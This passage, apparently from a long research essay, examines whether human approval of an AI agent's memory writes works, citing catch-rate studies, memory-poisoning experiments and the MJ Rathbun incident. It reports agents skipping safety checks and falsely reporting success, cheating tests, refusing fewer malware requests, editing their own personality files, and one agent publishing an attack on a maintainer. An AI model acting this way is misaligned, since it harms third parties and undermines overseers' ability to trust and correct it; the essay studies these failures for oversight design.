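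Even after these deductions, a large gap remains. If people doing real work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41 per cent, less than half the classifier's rate. The trial is good evidence that routine command prompts get little scrutiny, but much weaker evidence of what a careful person could catch if given a better request.

### Independent studies of people supervising agents

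The closest independent study had a more favourable result for human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action, each described in plain language with the recipient, the data or the amount of money involved. This group blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

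That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's professionals, on actions that were often less obviously bad. The plain descriptions, the short session, and the high share of requests that deserved a refusal (more than a third) may each have helped. A person who has just turned down a $25 lounge pass has a reason to keep reading, whereas Anthropic's testers could go through dozens of harmless prompts before seeing a harmful one.

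Even so, the results varied widely with the action. Of the 34 people who approved everything by hand, 7 let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, and 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but it sounds like something a good assistant would do. The migration note also looks like helpful work, so it may be harder to refuse than a note that looked like theft.

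Yan tested two other arrangements. In one, a model screened the actions and referred ten of them to the user, including all seven that overreached. Users still approved 46.1 per cent of the overreach. In the other, people wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach referred to them. Some had said beforehand that the agent should never take certain actions, but when 56 of those came up for approval, they allowed 24. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, although those who wrote rules blocked the least, as one would expect if approval can produce false assurance.

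*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents that worked with a person performed better than fully autonomous ones. This is compatible with a low catch rate, because a user can see and correct a mistake that obstructs the task, such as opening the wrong page, while a harmful memory entry may obstruct nothing until weeks later.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how 36 programmers handled hidden defects that a coding agent sometimes introduced into its code. The defective code passed the automatic checks, but the instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

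Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who caught a defect had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Frequent use of AI agents did not help. After participants had seen the results of their first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice may explain part of the rise, but the rise also suggests that reviewers improve when someone tells them what they missed. Memory reviewers hardly ever get such feedback, because people rarely trace a bad session to a note accepted months earlier.

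Practitioners' self-reports fit these results. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third admitted to becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. However, 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent at unexpected requests. Saving a memory is technically a write, but it doesn't look like the kind people worry about.

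### No trial of approving memory writes

No published trial appears to have measured how many harmful memory writes people catch when they approve or refuse each one as an agent proposes it. Every figure above comes from commands, everyday actions or finished code. An experimenter could easily adapt Anthropic's method by replacing one pending note in a session and recording whether the person approves it.

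The nearest thing to a test of human approval is in an appendix to *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), a study of memory entries altered to cause harm later. At least three people reviewed each entry as part of ordinary maintenance and decided whether to keep it, without knowing which entries had been altered. They kept 80.4 per cent of the altered entries and 88.7 per cent of the clean ones.

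If these figures are read as approval decisions, the reviewers caught 19.6 per cent of the altered entries and refused 11.3 per cent of the harmless ones. They were therefore only slightly more suspicious of the altered entries than of the clean ones. They saw one entry at a time and had not been present for the conversation that produced it, so they had less context than an engineer reviewing a note about their own work. But they also had an advantage over that engineer, because reading memories was their main task and they had no other job to resume.

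Most research on memory controls has not measured how many unwanted memories they stop. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a gate that keeps chosen categories of private information out of an assistant's memory, and asked 15 people to compare it with deleting memories afterwards. Participants found the gate more usable and more trustworthy, and preferred setting a rule once to managing each disclosure. The study did not count the unwanted memories that either method stopped. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control whatever they let through, so trust is a poor substitute for that count.

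### How much reassurance a catch rate can support

Without a measured catch rate for memories, the best available approach is to ask what each plausible rate would allow. With *c* as the catch rate and *k* as the factor by which reassurance raises the agent's exposure, the earlier break-even condition sets a ceiling on *k*:

$$k < \frac{1}{1-c}$$

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that memory reviewers do as well as Anthropic's testers, so that *c* is 0.136. The limit is then 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16, so a 16 per cent rise in exposure cancels the whole benefit. A team could reach that limit by letting an agent that already works on six databases work on a seventh. With a catch rate of 90 per cent, exposure would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit.

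| Catch rate | Taken from | Exposure factor that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 1.05 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 1.16 |
| 19.6% | *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, altered memory entries | 1.24 |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects in code | 1.65 |
| 59.6% | Yan, every action approved by hand | 2.5 |
| 90% | assumed, for illustration | 10 |

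The limit in the last column is also the *R₀* below which reviewers could stop an aim from spreading, where *R₀* is the average number of new sessions the aim would reach without them. For reviewers with the testers' catch rate, the limit is 1.16.

Nobody has measured *k* for memory approval, and it could be below 1 because prompts slow an agent down, which gives it fewer chances to do harm. Anthropic says that adopters of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. If removing the prompts caused all of that increase, and if exposure rises in step with output, then exposure with prompts was 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, of its level without them. With the testers' catch rate, harm would fall to 0.8 × 0.864, or about 0.69, of its unrestricted level, and most of the reduction would come from slowing the agent down. Both assumptions are generous. The first may be wrong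 because busier teams may have been the ones that adopted auto mode.

The same sum shows why a company might accept more exposure in exchange for a better filter. At 1.25 times the output and an 89 per cent catch rate, harm comes to 1.25 × 0.11, or about 0.14. The 0.14 depends on a catch rate measured with obviously dangerous commands. Neither the testers nor the classifier was given memory entries, so a company would have to guess both *c* and *k* for those.

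### When the same entry comes back

A refusal keeps an entry out of the store, but it does not necessarily stop the agent from proposing the entry again. The agent may begin its next session with no record of the refusal, meet a similar situation and draft the same note. If a harmful entry comes up *n* times and each review is independent, the reviewers have to refuse it every time. The chance that it gets through at least once is therefore

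$$P = 1 - c^{\,n}$$

At the testers' catch rate, an entry has an 86 per cent chance of getting in at the first attempt and a 98 per cent chance within two. Good reviewers who catch 90 per cent of such entries only delay it. Its chance of getting in is then 10 per cent for a single proposal, 27 per cent over three, 52 per cent over seven and 65 per cent over ten, so an entry proposed every week would probably enter the store within two months.

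Real reviews are not independent. A reviewer who refused the note on Monday may recognise it on Thursday and be less likely to approve it, or may be tired of arguing with the agent and be more likely to. Recent failures also affect attention. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and having seen a failure at some earlier point brought no overall benefit, but the results suggest that a visible failure makes people careful for a short time. An entry that returns after a week without failures may therefore get a less careful review. Independence is most realistic where a team shares one memory store, because a note that one engineer refused may go next to a colleague who has never seen it.

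A system can limit the number of attempts. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and it ends the process if no user is present. A similar limit on memory proposals would cap *n* only within a session, but entrenched goals develop across sessions.

A refusal would last longer if it covered a note's aim as well as its wording. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For memory, this would let the engineer refuse "Always finish the migration, even if told to wait" together with any later note to the same effect. A person or program would then have to recognise that "treat pause requests as low priority" has the same aim, which is harder than matching words. The system would also need to keep a list of refused aims across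 sessions, where the agent could not edit it.

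## Experiments in which harmless-looking memories made agents less safe

A reviewer can refuse a harmful aim only after recognising it as harmful. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, memories that looked accurate, useful or irrelevant made agents behave less safely. Most of these experiments involved no attacker, though attackers can also plant harmful memories.

Some agents refused fewer harmful requests, while others applied a preference or a permission to tasks where it did not belong. Neither change shows that an agent has acquired a lasting goal, and only one of the studies comes close to showing that.

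### A coding agent that refused fewer requests for malware

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that turns its past work into strategies for later tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and spent three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. They then gave it its saved strategies and memories along with the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious programs such as spyware and ransomware. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 for a clear refusal to 10 for working malware.

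Without the memories, the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4 per cent), and 1 attack succeeded (0.6 per cent). With the memories, it refused 87 requests (54.4 per cent), and 33 attacks succeeded (20.6 per cent). In the other 40 cases, the agent did not refuse, but its answer did not count as a successful attack.

The strategies came from ordinary bug fixes. With them, the agent solved 60 per cent of 50 coding problems, up from 46 per cent. A reviewer who checked them for accuracy and usefulness would have had good reason to approve them.

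Part of the fall in refusals may have come from an instruction that appeared only in the second prompt, which told the agent to use its past strategies to help complete the current task. Repeating the test with that instruction and unrelated text in place of the strategies would show how much the strategies themselves contributed. But a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, also refused less after building up a memory of coding exercises in a different system, AgentNet. Its refusals fell from 46.3 to 11.9 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 53.1 to 75 per cent.

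In both cases, someone else proposed the malware. The agents became more willing to follow instructions, which is dangerous, but nothing suggests that either had begun to pursue malware as a goal of its own.

### A good rating, saved and reused

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that learn from ratings. In one simulation, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B began with an empty memory and handled 100 rounds of customer-service requests. After each round, a simulated customer scored the reply and the system saved the outcome. For each new request, the system showed the agent relevant past cases.

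The researchers tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its results were steady until, between rounds 50 and 60, it refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable and got a high score. With that success in memory, the agent began to treat refunds as a way to earn high scores, whatever the customer had asked for, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The saved record was true, because the refund happened and the customer was pleased, but it didn't show that the company should have refused the refund. A reviewer could have caught this by reading the original request, but probably not from "refund issued, customer very satisfied" alone.

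For a more controlled test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In each of 40 cases, an agent working in sales, customer service, medicine or finance was given six past interactions, three successful and three not. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the memories, but with them the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. In one run, an automatic judge marked 14 of GPT-5's 40 answers and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as unsafe. Human judges disagreed with it on at most two answers per model.

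In the medical case, the memory contained complaints from patients whom the agent had sent to hospital over false alarms. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest, steady breathing and drinking enough water. It explained that sending people to the emergency room had a success rate of 1 per cent.

In the customer-service case, the memories showed refunds succeeding 99.5 per cent of the time and policy explanations only 2 per cent. Real memories would rarely be this lopsided. An attentive reviewer should also have rejected at least one of the records, in which a customer asked about the returns policy and was surprised to get a refund.

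The medical agent's designers had already made high ratings its goal by defining success in its prompt as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. Shao and colleagues describe the agent as drifting from protecting the user to chasing ratings, but its memory only gave it a bad way of reaching a goal it already had.

### Private habits in professional work

A memory can also do damage in an unrelated task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios in which an agent uses a software tool for professional work while holding five or six memories of the user's private life. The memories suggest impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk or self-reliance. For example, an agent that knows the user skims novels may have to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

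For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that matter for performance, safety, security or compliance with regulations. They then counted how many moved to a worse value than the agent had chosen with no memory:

$$r = \frac{|D|}{|P^*|} \qquad\qquad \Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Here *P\** is the set of important settings and *D* is the set of those that got worse. The drift, Δ, is the rate with memories that suggest a trait minus the rate with equally mundane memories that do not. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait-suggesting memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the others. A conference abstract for an earlier version of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* covers seven models and instead uses a judge's score from 1 to 5, which rose by up to 3.6 points.

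The scenarios were designed as worst cases. The software that generated them revised each one over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and Dabas and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates for ordinary use. The drift did not depend entirely on this tailoring. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85 per cent of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4.

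To find out why this happens, they compared the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, when it read the memories and when it received an explicit instruction, such as to favour speed in every tool call. Both shifted the activity in the same direction, so the model was treating a fact about someone's private life much as it would treat an order. The shift was probably a cause of the bad choices, because pushing the activity the opposite way restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

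A reviewer would have no reason to refuse a note that the user skims novels. To see the danger, they would have to know which tools the agent will use months later and which of those tools' settings resemble the user's habits. Such settings are fairly common. A scan of 6,062 tools in a public registry flagged 608 as susceptible. In the self-reliance scenarios, some of the worse settings removed approval steps, so a person could approve a harmless-looking note that later weakened human approval somewhere else.

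Here the agent misapplies a preference. It still does the job the user gave it, but with worse settings.

### "You should prioritize speed here"

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested a case closer to the migration one. An agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent saved a note. The researchers then gave that note to the same model in a new session, along with a simulated high-stakes task that included a good reason to stop and check.

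Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 per cent, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent. The notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run without interrupting anyone.

In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here". A judge model classified 77 to 99 per cent of the resulting notes as standing goals, depending on which model wrote them. Only 32 of 575 notes tied speed to the original task. When Sonnet 4.6 had a speed note on coding tasks where an optional check would have revealed the problem, it acted without running the check in 72 per cent of cases.

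This is the best evidence among these experiments that an agent can turn a passing remark into a lasting goal. It covers saving the goal and acting on it later, but not reinforcing it over time, which is also part of goal entrenchment. The agents couldn't do that because they received the note automatically in one later session and had no tool for writing new ones.

In a separate experiment, agents did update their own notes as they repaired outdated software tests over ten sessions. The right repair each time was to change the test and leave the program alone, and many agents recorded this as a procedure. Liang and colleagues then gave the notes to agents working on ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass the tests is to violate the task's specification. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 per cent, though Claude Fable 5's hardly changed. The advice had been right in all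 ten sessions, but a careful reviewer might have asked for the notes to include the reason those tests were wrong.

Liang and colleagues distinguish a note that covers too much from an agent that reads too much into a note. If sc(*H*) is the set of situations in which the original conversation *H* justifies some behaviour, and sc(*m*) is the set that the wording of note *m* covers, then the note is too broad when

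$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

A permission note is broader than the user's instruction if it covers at least one situation that the conversation did not. If the note left out the word "here", a reviewer who took part in the conversation can fix it by putting the word back. Reviewers would have many notes to fix, since a model rated 93 per cent of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction.

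Narrower wording would not solve the whole problem. When the researchers replaced the notes with raw transcripts, which preserve exactly what the user said, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases. The breadth of a note also did not consistently predict how much harm it did. Liang and colleagues conclude that checking only the text of notes is "not enough", which is a problem for an approval screen that shows little else.

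### Three entries that each deserve approval

Suppose that over a few weeks the migration agent proposes these three entries, and that all of them are true:

- "The team counts a migration as successful if it finishes inside the maintenance window."
- "The final row-count check takes 40 minutes and has passed on every migration so far."
- "Priya does not want messages during a maintenance window. Send a summary afterwards."

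The first describes how the team measures its work, the second is an accurate observation, and the third is a reasonable request from a colleague. Rejecting any of them would keep a useful fact from the agent.

One night the agent is moving customer accounts with half an hour left in the migration window. The first entry gives it a reason to finish on time, the second makes the row-count check look expendable, and the third discourages it from asking the one person who would insist on the check. It skips the check and reports success. Then it proposes a fourth entry, "Skipping the row-count check keeps migrations inside the window." The agent is now putting finishing on time ahead of keeping the data intact, which is what its users wanted. A reviewer should reject the fourth entry, but the accounts have already been moved without the check.

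Nobody has tested this trio, but *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of harm from combined memories. An office assistant had stored two legitimate emails, one about £15,000 in severance pay for one employee and one about £25,000 for another. Its summariser merged them into a range for "European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure in neither email. If the approval rule covered summaries, a reviewer could have rejected this one before the third employee asked.

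Let *h*(*S*) be the chance of an unsafe action when the agent has the store *S*. The risk added by a new entry *m* is then

$$\Delta(m \mid S) = h(S \cup \{m\}) - h(S)$$

The risk an entry adds depends on what else is in the store. Each entry in the trio might add almost no risk to an empty store, but the last to arrive could add a great deal to a store that already contains the other two. An approved entry can also become riskier as others are added, even if its text stays the same. A store of 50 entries contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, far more than anyone could check by hand.

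Testers in Anthropic's trial approved commands that were plainly dangerous. Someone reviewing the three entries could read each one carefully and still have no reason to reject it, because the relevant facts are in other entries or in future tasks.

The experiments do not show how often harm comes from combinations of memories rather than single ones. Shao and colleagues supplied their hand-written memories in sets, so their results do not isolate the effect of any one memory. Dabas and colleagues found that even a small share of trait-related memories could produce nearly the maximum drift, which suggests that one or two entries are sometimes enough. Reviewers who check one entry at a time would have trouble catching either kind of harm, because a note about skimming novels looks harmless both on its own and alongside other entries.

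### Showing reviewers the whole store or its effects

Supporters of approval can reply that designers don't have to show entries one at a time. Someone who read the three entries together, and considered what an agent would do with them when running late, would have a fair chance of spotting the problem. That is plausible for a short store, but one with hundreds of entries would take a long time to read at every proposed change. No published test appears to show how often people notice such combinations.

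A better option may be to test how the memory store changes the agent's behaviour and show the reviewer the result. Designers could adapt a method from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who freeze a copy of the memory after a given number of tasks, then run a fixed set of requests with that copy and again with no memory. For office assistants, they attribute a violation to memory if the answer is unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they can trace the unsafe content to something the agent retrieved. The requests need to stay fixed because an agent's work may become more sensitive over time, regardless of what it remembers.

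Across eight memory designs, violations tended to increase as ordinary memories accumulated. Changing the order of the tasks made little difference, so the contents of the store seem to matter more than the sequence, which supports assessing the store as a whole. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators about 91 per cent of the time. However, one of the two sets of requests contained only requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so its violation rates do not describe normal use.

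To estimate Δ directly, a system could run such tests with and without the proposed entry at approval time. The screen might then show the engineer that "with this entry, the agent skipped the row-count check in 7 of 20 test migrations". That would give them a much better reason to refuse than the entry's wording does. In their checklist for deploying agents that modify themselves, Shao and colleagues similarly recommend running an automatic safety test on each changed component before it goes live.

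The tests would often miss rare effects. If an entry causes an unsafe action in 5 per cent of relevant tasks, 20 independent tests have a 64 per cent chance of showing it at least once. At 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent. The tests also have to include the right situation, and someone testing a note about novels might never think of a catalogue merge. Reviewers would also need to repeat the tests done at approval as the store grew.

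Checking memories when the agent retrieves them avoids some of this guesswork, because the task is known by then. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved memories before the agent answers. In two evaluations on unseen requests, it caught 97.0 and 98.4 per cent of violations. Those figures are recall, so they do not measure how many safe requests it would also flag. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can drop the suspect memories, answer without memory or send the case for verification, perhaps by a person. This is good evidence for involving a reviewer when memories are used, but it does not show that people can make the same judgement when an agent first proposes an entry.

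Another repair is to tell the agent to use its memories more carefully. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still well below the original 99.4, and the agent solved as many coding problems as before. A similar instruction from Dabas and colleagues reduced GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for neutral memories.

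Dabas and colleagues also tried a filter that removes irrelevant memories before the agent acts. It removed every trait-related memory from their scenarios, where private life and work were strictly separate. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of misleading and contaminated memories, reports that letting the agent look up outside information when unsure and correct its own memory worked better than safety prompts alone. Under mandatory approval, a person would also have to approve each correction.

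## The MJ Rathbun agent and an operator who did not want to be asked

A better approval screen only helps a reviewer who wants to stop bad entries. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer. Its anonymous operator later said they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent told them about comments on its work.

The volunteer was Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. His series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is the fullest account of the case. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people install on their own machines. Willison (2026), in a link post with the same title as Shambaugh's series, reports that the agent had offered matplotlib a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue".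 Shambaugh turned it down under a policy requiring human contributors (Actuarial Review, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). According to Willison, the agent replied "Judge the code, not the coder" and linked to a 1,100-word blog post about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. The agent later posted an apology.

The operator came forward after six days, during which the agent kept running. They said they had set it up to fix bugs in scientific software and told it to blog about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. By their account, they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand, and when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh has no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, and he warns that the operator may have made up all of it. The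 AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) lists the case under a heading that includes "allegedly".

### A file the agent could rewrite

Every OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its personality. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, calls the file "the closest thing to a constitution" and notes that the agent can edit it. Such an edit is therefore a memory write, and it affects more sessions than most because OpenClaw loads SOUL.md in ordinary sessions whatever the task. A note about migrations has an effect only when it is retrieved as relevant.

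The copy that the operator published describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" with strong opinions. It has instructions to champion free speech and, under the heading "Don't stand down", not to let humans or AI bully or intimidate it. Two sentences near the end are about the file itself: "If you change this file, tell the user" and "This file is yours to evolve." Both also appear in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, so an operator could easily have left them in without thinking.

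Telling the user is notification rather than approval, because the edit takes effect at once and stays until someone objects. It also depends on the agent following an instruction in the same file it is free to rewrite. Willison quotes another OpenClaw user who had told an agent to wait for permission before acting on an inbox. The inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. OpenClaw reloads SOUL.md, so an instruction there is less likely to be lost this way, but nothing forces the agent to obey it.

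A late objection may not fully undo the edit either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small preliminary experiment in which an agent began with a cautious description of itself. The experimenter replaced this with a decisive one that favoured action and few caveats, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original. Afterwards, the agent still showed more of the decisive description's traits than it had at the start, presumably because its memories still carried them. If the effect is general, a user who reads a notification weeks later and deletes the offending line has only partly fixed the problem.

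### Where the combative lines came from

Shambaugh, the target of the attack, puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and posted it without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed it or knowingly let it happen, and 5 per cent that a person was posing as an AI. He is well informed, but these are one person's judgements.

Shambaugh's evidence for autonomy is mostly timing and style. He found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The agent's long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. They had straight apostrophes, while the operator's own post had curly ones, as if pasted from a word processor. This makes a human author unlikely, but the operator could still have typed one instruction during those 59 hours. After the security writer Schneier (2026) relayed the story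 in *Malicious AI*, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

The agent also commented on GitHub that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident. This only weakly supports the operator's story, because the same comment gave a confused description of who had deployed the agent, and the operator had access to at least some of the agent's accounts.

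Shambaugh describes two versions of the autonomous explanation but doesn't give separate odds for them. In one, the operator wrote SOUL.md more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In the other, the agent edited the file repeatedly and its values drifted. He thinks the truth is probably in between, with some lines from the operator and some from the agent. The difference matters little to him because the harm was the same, but it is very important for mandatory approval, which applies only to what the agent writes.

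The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", an error more typical of a person than of a language model. This makes it less likely that the agent composed the line itself, though it doesn't settle who wrote it, since the agent could have copied it from a message or a web page. There is no similar clue about who wrote "Don't stand down".

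Much of the rest could have come from a third source. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that users can paste in to make an agent rewrite its own file. The prompt asks for strong opinions, brevity, humour and well-placed swearing, and nearly all of its wording for these also appears in Rathbun's file. It tells the agent to speak up "if I'm about to do something dumb", and Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", which is how an agent might rephrase that request. The guide may have appeared after the incident, but its wording does circulate, and the research agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has much of it too. The prompt contains nothing about gods, free speech or standing down. If the operator used it or something like it, the agent wrote most of the file at their request, as an edit, and someone added the combative lines separately.

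Agents can revise descriptions of themselves. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which agents edited their own identity profiles, 27 of the 111 boundaries they added in a pilot concerned self-deception, which has little to do with picking fights. The study describes its findings as descriptive and calls for tests of whether such revisions predict later behaviour. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an owner found his agent's SOUL.md mostly unchanged, apart from a short section on what it had learned. Neither example rules out drift into "Don't stand down", but they give little reason to assume it.

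### Would approval have kept "Don't stand down" out?

Suppose that the agent did propose the line and that OpenClaw would not save it until the operator agreed.

An engaged reviewer would have had a fair chance of refusing the line "Don't stand down." The agent was sending unrequested work to strangers who were entitled to reject it, so persistence suited it less than it might suit an agent fixing code on its owner's machine. A reviewer who kept that in mind could have changed the line to something like "If a maintainer says no, thank them and move on." On a bad day, the same reviewer might have read the original as harmless encouragement. OpenClaw presents SOUL.md as the place for tone and bluntness, and the line sounds like tone even though it affects what the agent does when someone rejects its work.

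The reviewer would also have had to notice that Rathbun's file lacks the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally", which appears in one version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*. If the agent started from that version, someone or something removed a rule that might have held back the blog post. The personality guide's prompt tells an agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate, which could easily include a cautious rule about public statements. In that case, an approval screen that showed only additions would have hidden the deletion, which was the more important change.

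If the aggression came from Moltbook, the reviewer had an even harder job. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), an agent joins the network by adding a line to another of its files. The line tells the agent to fetch a page from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow the instructions there. Even if a person read that line carefully before approving it, Moltbook could change the page the same afternoon without anyone asking for approval again.

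The agent's actual operator would probably have approved the edit. They answered the agent's messages but left decisions to it, and accepting a one-line edit would have taken less effort than typing "respond how you want". If they had ignored the request, the line would have stayed out, so a rule that treats silence as refusal gives some protection even when the reviewer is lazy. But OpenClaw is open-source software running on the operator's own machine, so an operator who finds the requests annoying can switch them off, even if approval is supposed to be mandatory.

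Showing test results on the approval screen might not have changed this operator's decision. Someone worried about maintainers would refuse a line that made the agent argue with them in public, but this operator called the project "a social experiment", and Shambaugh suspects they became too interested in the result to stop it. Sterz and colleagues would say that such a reviewer lacks fitting intentions, which more information does not supply. The operator did limit their own risks by isolating the agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it could not leak their personal data. The maintainers it contacted bore the other risks, and an approval rule would not have required anyone to ask them.

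The approval rule would not have applied if the operator typed the line into SOUL.md themselves. If they dictated the line and the agent saved it, the screen would have shown them their own words to approve.

A rough calculation puts these possibilities together. The chance that approving edits to SOUL.md would have prevented the attack is

$$P = 0.75 \times s \times c \times d$$

where 0.75 is Shambaugh's probability that the agent acted on its own, *s* is the chance, if it did, that the agent rather than the operator proposed the line, *c* is the chance that the reviewer would refuse it, and *d* is the chance that the attack would not have happened without it. Nobody knows *s* or *d*. The rest of the file still told the agent that it was a god with strong opinions, so *d* could be well below 1. Setting both at one half, a reviewer with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 13.6 per cent,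 would have prevented the attack with a probability of about 2.5 per cent. A reviewer who refused nine such lines in ten would raise this only to about 17 per cent.

Asking a person to approve the blog post would have been more direct, because its effect on Shambaugh was obvious from the text. An engaged operator would probably have stopped the post even after letting "Don't stand down" through, but this operator said they wanted a blog so that they could avoid getting messages.

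### What a recorded approval would have changed

Suppose instead that the operator had clicked "accept", the software had logged it, and the attack had gone ahead anyway. The log could have settled whether the agent or a person wrote parts of SOUL.md, which Shambaugh had to judge from spelling mistakes. He had publicly asked for the file's history, but the operator supplied only one version. The agent posted a copy that matched it except for the last several lines, which were missing and included the sentence about telling the user of changes. A log would show whether and when the agent proposed "Don't stand down", and what the file contained before. If a complete log showed no such proposal, the likeliest explanation would be that a person had typed the line directly.

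Mandatory approval would also have weakened one excuse. The blogger Jonas argues that the operator of such an agent can truthfully deny having told it to say any particular thing. Approving one line of a personality file would not remove that defence, because nobody would have approved the attack itself. But the operator could no longer claim not to know how the line got there. They would be criticised for agreeing to the line after reading it, or at least having had the chance to, rather than for not looking.

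This is a smaller change than it may seem, because the operator's own account already gives strong grounds for holding them responsible. They gave an agent with a combative personality a public blog, told it not to ask, and let it run for six days after the attack. People can call that negligent without showing that the operator signed off on a particular line. Even so, the operator's apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as beginning, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

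A recorded approval might also shift attention from OpenClaw, whose template invites agents to rewrite themselves, to whoever gave the last approval. In this case the approver would also have chosen the agent's task and left it running, so they would deserve much of the blame. An employee who approved the same line because a manager wanted the queue cleared would deserve less, although the two log entries could be identical.

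The log would have helped Shambaugh only if he could obtain it, and it would have been on a machine controlled by an anonymous operator with good reason to withhold or edit it. Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable. A log tied to a real name and kept by someone other than the operator would serve those aims, even if the operator had approved every line without reading it.

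## Legal duties of human oversight and who is blamed when it fails

A log of approvals would show who approved adding "Don't stand down" to SOUL.md, but not whether that person had the time, knowledge or authority to refuse the line. Governments faced the same problem with earlier software. Many laws let an agency use an algorithm in decisions about bail, benefits or child protection as long as a person makes or checks the final decision. Legislators did not design these laws for changes to an agent's memory, but the laws have led to a long argument about when human approval counts as oversight, and there is some evidence about who is blamed when it doesn't.

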